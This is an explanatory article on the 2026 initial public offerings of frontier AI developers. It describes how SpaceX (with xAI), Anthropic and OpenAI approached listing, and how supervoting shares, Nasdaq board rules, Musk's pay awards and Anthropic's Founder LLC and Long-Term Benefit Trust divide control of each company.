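# Initial Public Offerings of Frontier AI Developers and Who Governs Them Afterwards

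## What going public means, and where the AI developers stand

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Three developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, took steps towards an IPO in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed in November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has filed confidentially for an IPO but postponed it to 2027. Google and Meta also build frontier models, but both listed long before they started doing so, and AI played no part in the terms of their listings.

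### Shares, votes, directors and the charter

A share is a portion of the ownership of a company. Its holder gets a portion of any profit the company pays out, can gain or lose on the share's price, and usually has a vote. Shareholders elect the board of directors and approve a few large matters such as mergers, but they do not run the company. Board members owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty. Because the board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions, whoever can elect the board has indirect control of the company.

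The charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets the classes of shares, the votes each class carries and the company's purpose. The default is one vote per share, but at all three companies voting power is not proportional to money invested: Musk holds 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, Anthropic's co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Changing a charter normally takes a board proposal and a shareholder vote. Before a listing, a few insiders can therefore set terms that bind later buyers.

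### What a private company already owes its investors

A private company also has obligations to its investors. Its directors owe the same fiduciary duties as a public company's. Lying to sell shares is fraud whether or not they trade on an exchange, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect the company's books. Large investors negotiate further rights by contract, such as regular accounts, the option to buy into later funding rounds, and sometimes a board seat or a veto.

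A company can also raise enormous sums without listing. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, including more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through their banks, according to *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* (Stephan, 2026). But a private company mostly chooses its investors and agrees with them on what information they will receive. It can also stop them from selling their shares. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, passed on a warning from Anthropic that any transfer of Anthropic stock without the company's approval would be void.

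Once a company is listed, it must publish its accounts and important news to everyone at once, on a schedule it does not set. Manx Radio noted that outsiders would learn for the first time whether Anthropic made a profit. Anyone can buy shares, and most holders can sell within seconds. The share price then gives a continuous public measure of how investors rate management, and its changes affect the wealth of every employee who holds stock. A large new group of people can also sue if the sale documents misled them.

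### From confidential draft to first trade

Anthropic's listing is a useful example of the procedure because its steps are well documented. At the start of December 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relayed a Financial Times story that the company had hired a law firm. A private funding round under way at the time valued it at $300 billion.

The formal process began on 1 June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A company must file this disclosure document, on Form S-1, before an IPO, and the prospectus is the part that investors receive. Because the submission is confidential, the SEC's staff can comment, and the company can make corrections or drop the plan, before rivals see any figures. Anthropic did not give a price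 or a number of shares, and said the submission gave it "the option to go public".

SEC staff check that the document contains what the law requires, send comments, and wait for amendments. They do not judge whether the company is a good investment or whether its products are safe. In Anthropic's case, almost five months passed between the draft and the public filing on 26 October.

The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explained that a company may not sell the shares or accept offers to buy them until its registration statement takes effect. That would ordinarily happen automatically twenty days after filing, but a standard paragraph on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) postpones the date until the SEC acts, so the SEC has final control over the timing.

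But it may talk to investors in a round of meetings called a roadshow. The banks that manage the sale, called underwriters, collect non-binding orders during the roadshow and learn how much investors would buy at each price. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's price range of $70 to $78 a share dates from 10 November. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) cites a Bloomberg account that orders came to about six times the shares on offer. That figure probably overstates demand, because investors who expect to receive a fraction of their order tend to ask for more than they want.

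Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration statement effective. The offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, up from a planned 825 million shares, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold 23,648,646 of those shares. That is exactly seven times 3,378,378, the number that Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* said each of the seven co-founders planned to sell, so each seems to have sold about $280 million of stock. Revell's (2026) *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors.

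The shares opened on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026). People who buy at the opening price in an IPO are usually not those who got the offer price. The 980 million shares were worth nearly $14 billion more at the first close than at the $83 offer price, and that gain went to the investors the underwriters had picked.

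Reports of the proceeds differ because of the overallotment option, or "greenshoe". Underwriters commonly sell more shares than the base offering contains, here 147 million more, and hold an option to buy that number from the company at the offer price. If the stock falls below the offer price, they can buy the extra shares in the market instead, which supports the price. If it rises, they use the option. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO bank closed position meant to stabilize stock* reported that Morgan Stanley exercised the whole option after one day of trading. The shares were down more than 11% that Friday, at about $86, and some investors were unhappy to lose a likely buyer so early.

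Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing on 20 November that the exercise of the overallotment option had raised the IPO's proceeds to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers that needs no registration. The amount raised has therefore been given as $81.3 billion (the base offering alone), $93.5 billion (with the overallotment), $107.3 billion (the base offering and the private placement) and $119.5 billion (all three).

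The last step is the lock-up, the period in which existing holders have agreed not to sell. The Tech Portal reported that it lasts up to 180 days for most of Anthropic's holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. About 3.6 billion shares can be sold sooner, roughly three times the number sold in the IPO. The public bought only between 8% and 9% of the shares outstanding.

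### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, so investors cannot buy shares in the AI developer without also buying into the rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX priced its shares at $135 on 11 June and raised $75 billion, then the largest IPO in history. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) reports that the stock closed its first day at $160.95, reached $225.64 on 16 June and had lost more than a fifth of that peak a week later. The Tech Portal puts the total raised after the overallotment at $85.7 billion, and Freedom Bunker puts it at $86.2 billion. Anthropic's offering was larger than either figure.

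OpenAI has moved in the other direction. On 8 June it announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, and said it was disclosing this mainly because it expected the news to leak. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News) quoted the company as undecided on timing, since some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". By late June the New York Times was reporting that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, ruled out 2026 in an interview on 11 September. Most recently, the Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI was working towards a listing in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*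 (2026).

Meanwhile, it is still raising money privately, with more difficulty than before. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and the round was still open. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) mentioned that it had already secured $11 billion at the lower valuation, presumably as a first part of the same round.

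### Two ways to value the same company

A valuation is a share price multiplied by a number of shares, so it depends heavily on which shares are counted. Shares outstanding already exist and have owners. A fully diluted count adds shares that the company may issue later: employees' options to buy stock, stock units that employees have yet to earn, and sometimes shares held in reserve for future grants. The share counts that Freedom Bunker published for Anthropic give the following totals at $83 a share. The counts come from a republished commentary and need checking against the prospectus, but the first and last totals match The Tech Portal's.

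| What the count includes | Shares (billion) | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding | 13.20 | $1.10 trillion |
| Adding employee options | 14.97 | $1.24 trillion |
| Adding unearned stock units | 16.04 | $1.33 trillion |
| Adding shares reserved for future grants | 18.09 | $1.50 trillion |

About $170 billion of the highest figure consists of shares that nobody has yet received.

Mixing the two bases produces false comparisons. Anthropic's share price rose 41%, from $58.90 in its May 2026 funding round to $83. Comparing the round's $965 billion valuation with $1.1 trillion suggests a gain of only 14%, because the May figure used a broader share count than shares outstanding. Exame reported on 1 December that Anthropic had arrived on the market at $1.5 trillion and was trading at about $1.4 trillion. If both figures are fully diluted, as the pairing suggests, the shares had fallen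 to about $77, below what IPO buyers paid. If the second counts only shares outstanding, they were trading above $100.

The money a company raises in an IPO is separate from its valuation. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* described Anthropic as poised to surpass SpaceX as the biggest market offering and cited SpaceX's $1.77 trillion as the record. That figure was SpaceX's valuation at its offer price, and the company raised less than a twentieth of it.

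### More scrutiny, or weaker constraints?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say their mission comes before profit when the two conflict. A company's mission constraints are the rules in law, charter or contract that allow or require it to put its mission first. People disagree about how going public affects these constraints.

The case for listing starts with disclosure. Two days after Anthropic's public filing, Mowshowitz (2026) published a long critical commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objecting that the company played down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to pay for safety. He could hold the company to its wording because securities law had required the company to publish it. But disclosure does not give outsiders a say in how a company is run. The National Law Review complained that SpaceX's public investors took on large risks with hardly any means of influencing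 or challenging management.

Altman has made the opposite case. He argued in an interview with Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, that OpenAI has to be able to make decisions that do not plainly serve its shareholders, and that the state of AI safety made this an "ill-advised moment" to list. His explanation deserves some caution, because the New York Times account that Ma cites says a top consideration in June was how SpaceX's listing had gone, and OpenAI's trouble with its current funding round shows that private investors can pressure a company too. Altman also does not want OpenAI to stay private for good. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) reports that he told reporters at the end of September that waiting too long would be "kind of bad for the world".

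The two cases are linked, because founders who cannot be outvoted can ignore shareholders who want more caution as easily as those who want faster growth. Does a listing add scrutiny to a frontier AI developer, weaken the constraints that tie it to its mission, or do both?

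## Supervoting shares and exchange board rules: the SpaceX listing

SpaceX is the clearest of the three cases because Elon Musk holds most of the votes. He controls the company through dual-class stock, in which two classes of shares receive the same dividends but carry different numbers of votes. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes each, and Musk owns more than 90% of them.

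Supervoting shares let a founder control a company while owning a small part of it. Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of all the shares, each with k votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder then holds kf / (kf + 1 − f) of the votes, which reaches one half when f = 1/(k + 1). That threshold is half the company at one vote per share, one eleventh (9.1%) at ten votes, and 4.8% at twenty. At ten votes per share, a founder who owns just over 9.1% can decide any majority vote but bears just over 9% of the loss from a bad decision.

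### How many votes Musk has

Musk held 42.5% of SpaceX's equity and 83.8% of the votes, according to a Reuters report in The Standard based on a filing of 4 May 2026. With the same equity, he would have held 88.1% of the votes if all his shares had been Class B and nobody else had owned Class B shares. His share of the votes was lower because about one in seven of his shares was Class A and a few other insiders also held Class B.

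Other accounts give different figures for Musk's control. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held roughly 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, as did Fortune (2026). Semafor put his votes at 85%, and Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, at nearly 85%. The figures differ mostly because people count different shares. The table uses the share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 3 June. The last three voting figures are the company's own, and the rest are calculated from the share counts.

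| What the count includes | Musk's equity | Musk's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the IPO, without 1.3 billion shares he has yet to earn | 42.4% | 80.1% |
| Before the IPO, with the unearned shares | 48.4% | 84.2% |
| Before the IPO, with the unearned shares and 350 million options | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| After the IPO, with both | 47.8% | 84.4% |
| After the IPO, with the unearned shares only | 46.4% | 82.4% |

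The unearned shares come from two pay awards. Musk can vote them now, although he may never own them outright. The options are counted because SEC rules treat an option exercisable within 60 days as a share already held. So the 85.1% that most later accounts repeat is a pre-IPO figure that includes votes Musk could not yet cast. After the listing, he could cast 82.4% of the votes (on a slightly different count of the Class B shares), or 82.3% once the underwriters had taken up their full overallotment, as SpaceX later announced. The 42.5% in the May filing probably excludes the unearned shares, while the 83.8% beside it includes them.

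### How far he could sell down

Two law professors, Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University, are the structure's most persistent academic critics. Their paper *Top IPO, Weak Governance* calculates how much of SpaceX Musk could sell without losing control. A Class B share generally converts to a Class A share when its holder sells it, so Musk loses ten votes with each one he sells and the buyer gains one. He would sell his Class A shares first, then Class B shares until he held half the votes. The other Class B holders have little reason to keep shares whose votes cannot change anything. Once they have sold or converted, the formula applies exactly and Musk needs 9.1% of the company to keep control.

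They wrote before the prospectus was public, and its terms let Musk go further than that. His 1.3 billion unearned shares amount to about 10% of the company. If the other Class B holders had converted their shares and he kept his job, Musk could sell every share he has earned, worth about $640 billion at the offer price, and still cast just over 52% of the votes with the unearned shares. Large new issues of Class A shares would reduce that margin.

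Musk can also keep control of the board with less than half of the total votes. As long as any Class B share exists, Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. Holders outside Musk's family of trusts own about 477 million Class B shares, so he could keep choosing most of the directors with slightly more Class B shares than that, or 3.6% of the company. If he fell below half of all votes, he would lose the power to choose the rest of the board and to pass ordinary shareholder resolutions alone.

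Bebchuk and Kastiel describe another route. Musk could get SpaceX to give every holder two new non-voting shares for each share they own, then sell the new shares he receives. This would turn two-thirds of his stake into cash without reducing his votes. A 9.1% holder who did this would end up with 3.0% of the company. SpaceX's charter already authorises 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, none of which will be in circulation after the IPO. A two-for-one distribution would take about 26 billion, so Musk would first need to amend the charter, which he has the votes to do.

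The charter lets Musk sell shares while keeping his votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel think he has good reason to sell, since SpaceX makes up most of his wealth and it would be prudent to diversify. Musk has complained that he has too little say at Tesla, his listed car company, which suggests that he values votes for their own sake.

### What the charter gives the Class B shares

SpaceX will have eight directors (Reuters had reported nine). Fifty-one per cent of the seats, rounded up, is five, and the initial directors in those seats are Musk, the company's president Gwynne Shotwell, and three outsiders: Antonio Gracias, Donald Harrison and Luke Nosek. All shareholders vote together on the other three seats, which Musk also controls with his 82% of the vote. He can remove any director without giving a reason or calling a meeting, because the charter allows shareholders to act by written consent.

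Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, so other shareholders cannot remove him. Class B holders, voting as a class, can also veto certain mergers and any charter amendment that affects their rights. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

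Many dual-class companies have a sunset clause, a charter term that ends the extra votes after a set date or event. National Law Review found no sunset clause at SpaceX. Musk's death would not necessarily end the arrangement either, because Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to family members, certain trusts, or others as part of estate planning.

Before SpaceX's registration statement came out, CalPERS (the pension fund for California's public employees) and two New York officials wrote to object to half a dozen rules reported in the press. Fortune found all of them in the filing. The objections went beyond voting rights. SpaceX's bylaws also send many shareholder disputes to arbitration, and Texas law lets the company block lawsuits by holders of less than 3% of its shares and proposals from small shareholders.

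### Pay that depends on Mars

Musk's salary has been $54,080 a year since 2019. His main compensation is two awards of restricted Class B shares. He holds and votes these shares from the start but can keep them only if he meets the awards' conditions.

The board granted Musk a billion of these shares on 13 January 2026, in 15 equal parts. Each part becomes his once SpaceX has reached a set market value and established a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants. The market-value levels rise in steps of $500 billion, from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. The second award, of 302 million shares in 12 parts, has market-value levels from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. It also requires SpaceX to complete data centres away from the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year, a thousand times the 100 gigawatts that the company describes as its goal for orbit.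 Both awards require Musk to stay employed at SpaceX, and the board decides whether he has met the conditions.

At its IPO valuation of $1.77 trillion, SpaceX had already passed three of the market-value levels in the first award and two in the second. The main obstacle to Musk receiving the billion shares is the Mars colony condition, which has no deadline, according to National Law Review.

Musk can already vote the shares in both awards, though he hasn't yet earned them. They carry 13 billion votes, a fifth of all the votes at SpaceX. He would have about 78% of the vote without them, but they would matter a great deal if he sold many of his other shares. The smaller award replaced one that xAI had given him in November 2025, which would have paid him in single-vote Class A shares for increases in valuation alone. He had already earned 25 million of those shares. In March 2026 he gave them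 up for shares that are much harder to earn but have ten votes each, all of which he could use immediately.

SpaceX had no compensation committee in 2025, and its board decided Musk's pay directly. Tesla set Musk's 2018 award through a similar process. A Delaware judge found that he had controlled that process and ordered the company to cancel the award, as National Law Review recounts. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025, on the narrow ground that cancellation was the wrong remedy. By then SpaceX and Tesla had both moved to Texas.

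### Nasdaq's board rules

An exchange sets conditions for the companies that trade on it, and several of Nasdaq's concern independent directors. Roughly, an independent director is one who does not work for the company and has no other relationship with it that would interfere with their judgement. A listed company must ordinarily follow four rules about them:

- Independent directors must make up a majority of the board.
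- A nominating committee made up only of independent directors must choose or recommend candidates for the board.
- A compensation committee, also wholly independent, must oversee executives' pay.
- An audit committee, again wholly independent, must oversee the accounts and the outside auditors.

A controlled company is exempt from the first three. Nasdaq defines it as one in which a single person or group holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. The usual argument for the exemption is that an owner with that much at stake will supervise the managers without help from the exchange. This argument fits SpaceX badly because its owner is also its chief manager.

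A listed company of this kind must have an audit committee. Nasdaq cannot waive this requirement because it comes from federal law, through an SEC rule adopted after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A newly listed company gets time to comply. SpaceX planned to start with two members, the venture capitalists Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson, and to name a third within a year. Nasdaq's clawback rule, which requires executives to return some of their pay if it was based on incorrect accounts, also still applies.

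SpaceX uses only part of the exemption. Its board classed a majority of its directors, five of eight, as independent (Ira Ehrenpreis, Glein, Harrison, Jurvetson and Nosek). The company uses the exemption for pay and nominations, which one committee handles. Ehrenpreis chairs the committee, and Nosek and Gracias are the other members. Gracias therefore helps decide Musk's pay, but he is not independent. He runs Valor, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to subsidiaries of Musk's xAI, and three of the leases total $20.2 billion over their full terms.

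The other five directors count as independent, although Ehrenpreis also sits on Tesla's board, Jurvetson used to, and Harrison is a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI. More importantly, Musk has enough votes to remove all five, including the members of the audit committee. That committee, which initially had two members, is the independent check on transactions between SpaceX and its insiders, and it approves or rejects most large ones. This role matters a lot at SpaceX because Musk's businesses deal with each other constantly. SpaceX and Tesla are developing an AI system together, called Macrohard, and SpaceX bought $131 million of Tesla Cybertrucks in 2025, according to National Law Review.

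The rules also cover only accounts, pay and nominations, because they were written to protect investors' money. They don't require independent directors to review the safety of a company's products, and neither of the two committees that SpaceX planned to set up at the IPO has that task.

### The case against permanent control

Bebchuk and Kastiel's basic objection is that as a controller's stake shrinks, he bears less of the loss from decisions that benefit him privately. Suppose a decision brings him a private benefit b, such as a good deal for another of his companies, but causes the shareholders as a whole a loss L. If he owns a fraction α of the shares, his part of the loss is αL, so he gains whenever L is less than b/α. At Musk's present 46.4%, a private benefit of $100 million would leave him ahead as long as SpaceX lost less than $215 million. At 9.1% that limit would rise to $1.1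 billion, and at 3.0% to $3.3 billion.

In the formula, Musk cares only about money, though his pay awards suggest that he wants other things too. It still shows why selling down his stake is a risk for everyone else, since he keeps his votes but has less reason to use them well.

Written a few weeks later with the prospectus in hand, *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) argues that even investors who think Musk is the best person to run the company have reasons to worry. Someone who is very good at increasing a company's value may still take too much of it for himself. Musk may be the right leader at 54 but no longer at 84, or he may leave control to heirs whom the prospectus does not name. He can sell most of his shares. SpaceX has also promised to keep him as chief executive, but he has made no promise about his hours, and he spent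 months away from Tesla while he was buying Twitter and later working for the US government.

They overstate their case when they write that the charter leaves Musk free to take any business opportunity presented to SpaceX. The clause is very broad, but it has an exception for opportunities offered to a director or officer expressly and solely in that role. An offer addressed to Musk as chief executive of SpaceX would still belong to SpaceX. Someone who runs several companies can usually say that an offer came to him in more than one capacity, so the exception may not protect shareholders much. Bebchuk discloses that he was an expert in the litigation over Musk's Tesla pay.

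### Do buyers get a lower price in return?

Some economists would say the founder pays for all this himself, because investors can read the charter before they buy and will offer less for the shares if its terms are bad. A founder who wants the best price then has a reason to choose good terms. The idea goes back to Michael Jensen and William Meckling, financial economists writing in 1976.

Bebchuk and Kastiel answer that Musk owned only about 40% of SpaceX before the IPO. Suppose the structure brings him $100 million in private benefits and reduces the company's value by $200 million. He keeps the $100 million and bears $80 million of the loss, while the other early shareholders bear $120 million. He gains $20 million overall, and the shareholders as a whole lose $100 million, even though the new investors paid a fair price.

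It is also doubtful that the price was fair in this sense. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has said that people who dislike SpaceX's governance should not buy the shares, according to a list of readings by Epstein, in *Public Company, Private Control*. The law professor Ann Lipton told Reuters that most portfolio managers would find that very difficult, because SpaceX is so large that a manager who leaves it out will fall behind the market if it rises. Someone who has to buy regardless of the terms cannot demand a discount for them. The ratings firm MSCI gave SpaceX its lowest grade, with 3.2 out of 10 for governance, and the shares still rose 19% on their first day. Buyers may still have taken governance into account, since they might have paid even more for the same company with one vote per share. The IPO was also only the first sale, and Bebchuk and Kastiel, writing after it, expected the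 public to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of further shares from early investors as the lock-ups ended.

### The case for leaving the founder alone

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, is the best-known academic defence of founder control. They consider a founder who believes in a plan that outsiders cannot properly assess, perhaps because it depends on knowledge that is hard to communicate or because reasonable people disagree about it. If shareholders can replace the founder, they may do so in a bad year, before the plan has had time to work. Control lets the founder carry on, and if the plan succeeds, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares. Some investors accept this happily. Joel Shulman, whose fund owns SpaceX stock, told Reuters that he would rather have Musk "making these decisions and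 be in control".

SpaceX's AI business is a good example of what they have in mind. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost $2.5 billion from operations, about twice what the satellite internet business earned, and took $7.7 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending. Shareholders who invested for the rockets and satellites might well want to stop this, but they can't. If Musk is right about AI, they will be glad they couldn't. His control would also let him hold back a dangerous model at the expense of profits, but nothing obliges him to. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good.

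Goshen and Hamdani argue that a founder should be free to run the business as he sees fit, but that minority shareholders need strong protection against a founder who enriches himself at their expense. SpaceX gives its founder that freedom but weakens the protection through its waiver of business opportunities, its arbitration bylaw and its strict requirements for bringing lawsuits. A reader could therefore accept all of Goshen and Hamdani's theory and still object to SpaceX's charter.

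### What happens as dual-class companies age

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a founder needs only a limited time to show whether a vision works. In a 2017 article that National Law Review summarises, Bebchuk and Kastiel argued that the benefits of founder control shrink as the founder's knowledge becomes less of an advantage, while the drawbacks of being unable to replace the founder grow.

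Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018). Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly around the IPO, but the premium disappeared about six to nine years later. In the same year, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported that seven or more years after the IPO, dual-class companies without a sunset clause traded at a discount to those with one. Morningstar quotes the asset owner Railpen as saying that companies without time limits on unequal voting rights generally underperform.

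These studies compare companies that chose their own terms. Founders who agree to a sunset clause may be more confident or run better businesses, in which case the clause is more a sign of quality than a cause of it. SpaceX is also an odd fit for studies that count years from the IPO. It was 24 years old when it listed and Musk had run it throughout, so on the ageing argument his advantage should already have faded. Its investors evidently think it has not. xAI, however, dates only from 2023.

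The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants dual-class companies to return to one vote per share within seven years of listing. Other proposals allow up to fifteen years. A seven-year clause would have ended Musk's extra votes in June 2033. SpaceX could still adopt one, but it would need Musk's vote because it would change the rights of the Class B shares.

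## Anthropic's two controllers: the founders' share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

At SpaceX, one person controls every shareholder vote and therefore chooses the board. Anthropic's charter divides these powers between two bodies. The company's seven co-founders control shareholder votes through Founder LLC, which owns a single Class F share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors through a single Class T share. Anthropic told investors that the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, citing CNBC.

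### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Only two, A and N, carry economic rights, meaning a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if the company is sold or liquidated. The other three exist to assign votes. The table draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* "General matters" are nearly everything shareholders vote on, including elections to the board seats the trust does not fill.

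| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share, with 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
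| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Class N shares let a business partner invest without getting votes. The $26.0 billion of non-voting shares that Anthropic sold alongside its IPO presumably belong to this class. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. They make up 6.4% of the shares outstanding. Lichtenberg gives the figure as about 5% of the company, which fits a fully diluted count.

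Partners without votes can still have influence through contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to documents attached to the registration statement and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The same documents cap Amazon's stake at 12%.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allotting Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. These votes apply only to certain protections in the charter, so the importance of the class depends on whether those protections include the powers of the trust.

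### The founders' arithmetic

Extra votes for founders are now common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, although three years is a short test of a structure that may last for decades. Anthropic is unusual because the founders' extra votes do not depend on how many shares they keep.

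The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, slightly more than all the Class A shares combined, however many other shares exist. Issuing new shares therefore cannot dilute Founder LLC's voting power, whereas Musk's share of the vote at SpaceX falls if the company issues enough single-vote stock.

Each co-founder also owns between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares. The holdings that the Financial Express lists from the revised prospectus total 1.70 billion shares, including some stock options. That is 12.9% of the 13.20 billion shares outstanding and was worth about $141 billion at the offer price. These Class A shares give the co-founders part of the other 49.9% of the votes, which Lichtenberg describes as split among public shareholders.

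If the seven hold a fraction s of the Class A shares, their combined share of the vote is 50.1% + 49.9% × s. If every outstanding share is counted as Class A, s is 12.9% and the total is 56.5%. The true figure is probably higher, because Class N shares don't count toward the vote. If a quarter of the outstanding shares were Class N, the seven would have 58.7%. The Class F share alone decides ordinary resolutions, so the seven's Class A votes matter only when a decision needs more than a simple majority.

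Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. That would leave them with 2.6% of the company and, if the recipients voted independently, about 51.4% of the vote. Some recipients may not, since Rijo found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each member of Founder LLC has one vote, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share. The four smallest holdings add up to 7.3% of the shares outstanding, and to about 1.5% once their owners have given away 80%. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning about small stakes, four co-founders who owned 1.5% of the company and gained $100 million privately from a decision would profit overall unless it cost shareholders more than about $6.8 billion, provided they ignored the loss to their charities. The pledge therefore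 reduces what the co-founders would personally lose from self-dealing, but it also reduces what they would lose by holding back a profitable model for the public's benefit.

The seven members are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at the company since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the plan, which spreads power beyond the chief executive, with SpaceX. But the members have been close colleagues for years and left OpenAI together in 2020, so they may disagree less often than seven strangers would.

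When a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, the founders' Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The Class A shareholders then decide the outcome. If a fraction p of the Class A votes favours a proposal, Class A contributes 49.9% × p of the total vote and Class F contributes 50.1% × p, which add up to p.

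The seven members will rarely deadlock, because seven yes-or-no votes cannot tie. A deadlock would require an abstention, a choice between several options, or a departure that left an even number of members. In a three-to-three split, the co-founders' Class A votes would almost cancel out because their holdings differ by less than 2%, and outside shareholders would decide.

Departures also reduce the number of members needed for a majority, to three if five remain and to two if three remain. The Amodei siblings now need two allies to direct the Class F share, but they would need none if only they and one other co-founder remained.

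### Who elects the directors

Popular AI warns against adding the two controllers' powers as though they were percentages of the same vote. Founder LLC and the trust together elect the whole board, but Founder LLC's 50.1% doesn't count in electing the directors the trust chooses, and the trust generally has no vote on anything else.

Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis of the charter then in force by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Holders of common stock had elected the two Amodeis, and holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had apparently elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, which had filled three of them with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan,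 chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Under the listing terms, Founder LLC's majority normally decides every election that the trust does not, so outside investors lost their power to choose a director when the company went public.

Accounts differ over the trust's fourth seat. NDTV Profit reports that the trust elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors, or four on a board of seven. Mowshowitz agrees on the majority but calls one of the seats "trickier". His remark would make sense under one version of the terms, in which the trust elects three directors freely but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee for the fourth. Both accounts would then be correct if the trust alone elects all four directors. The listing charter can show which terms apply.

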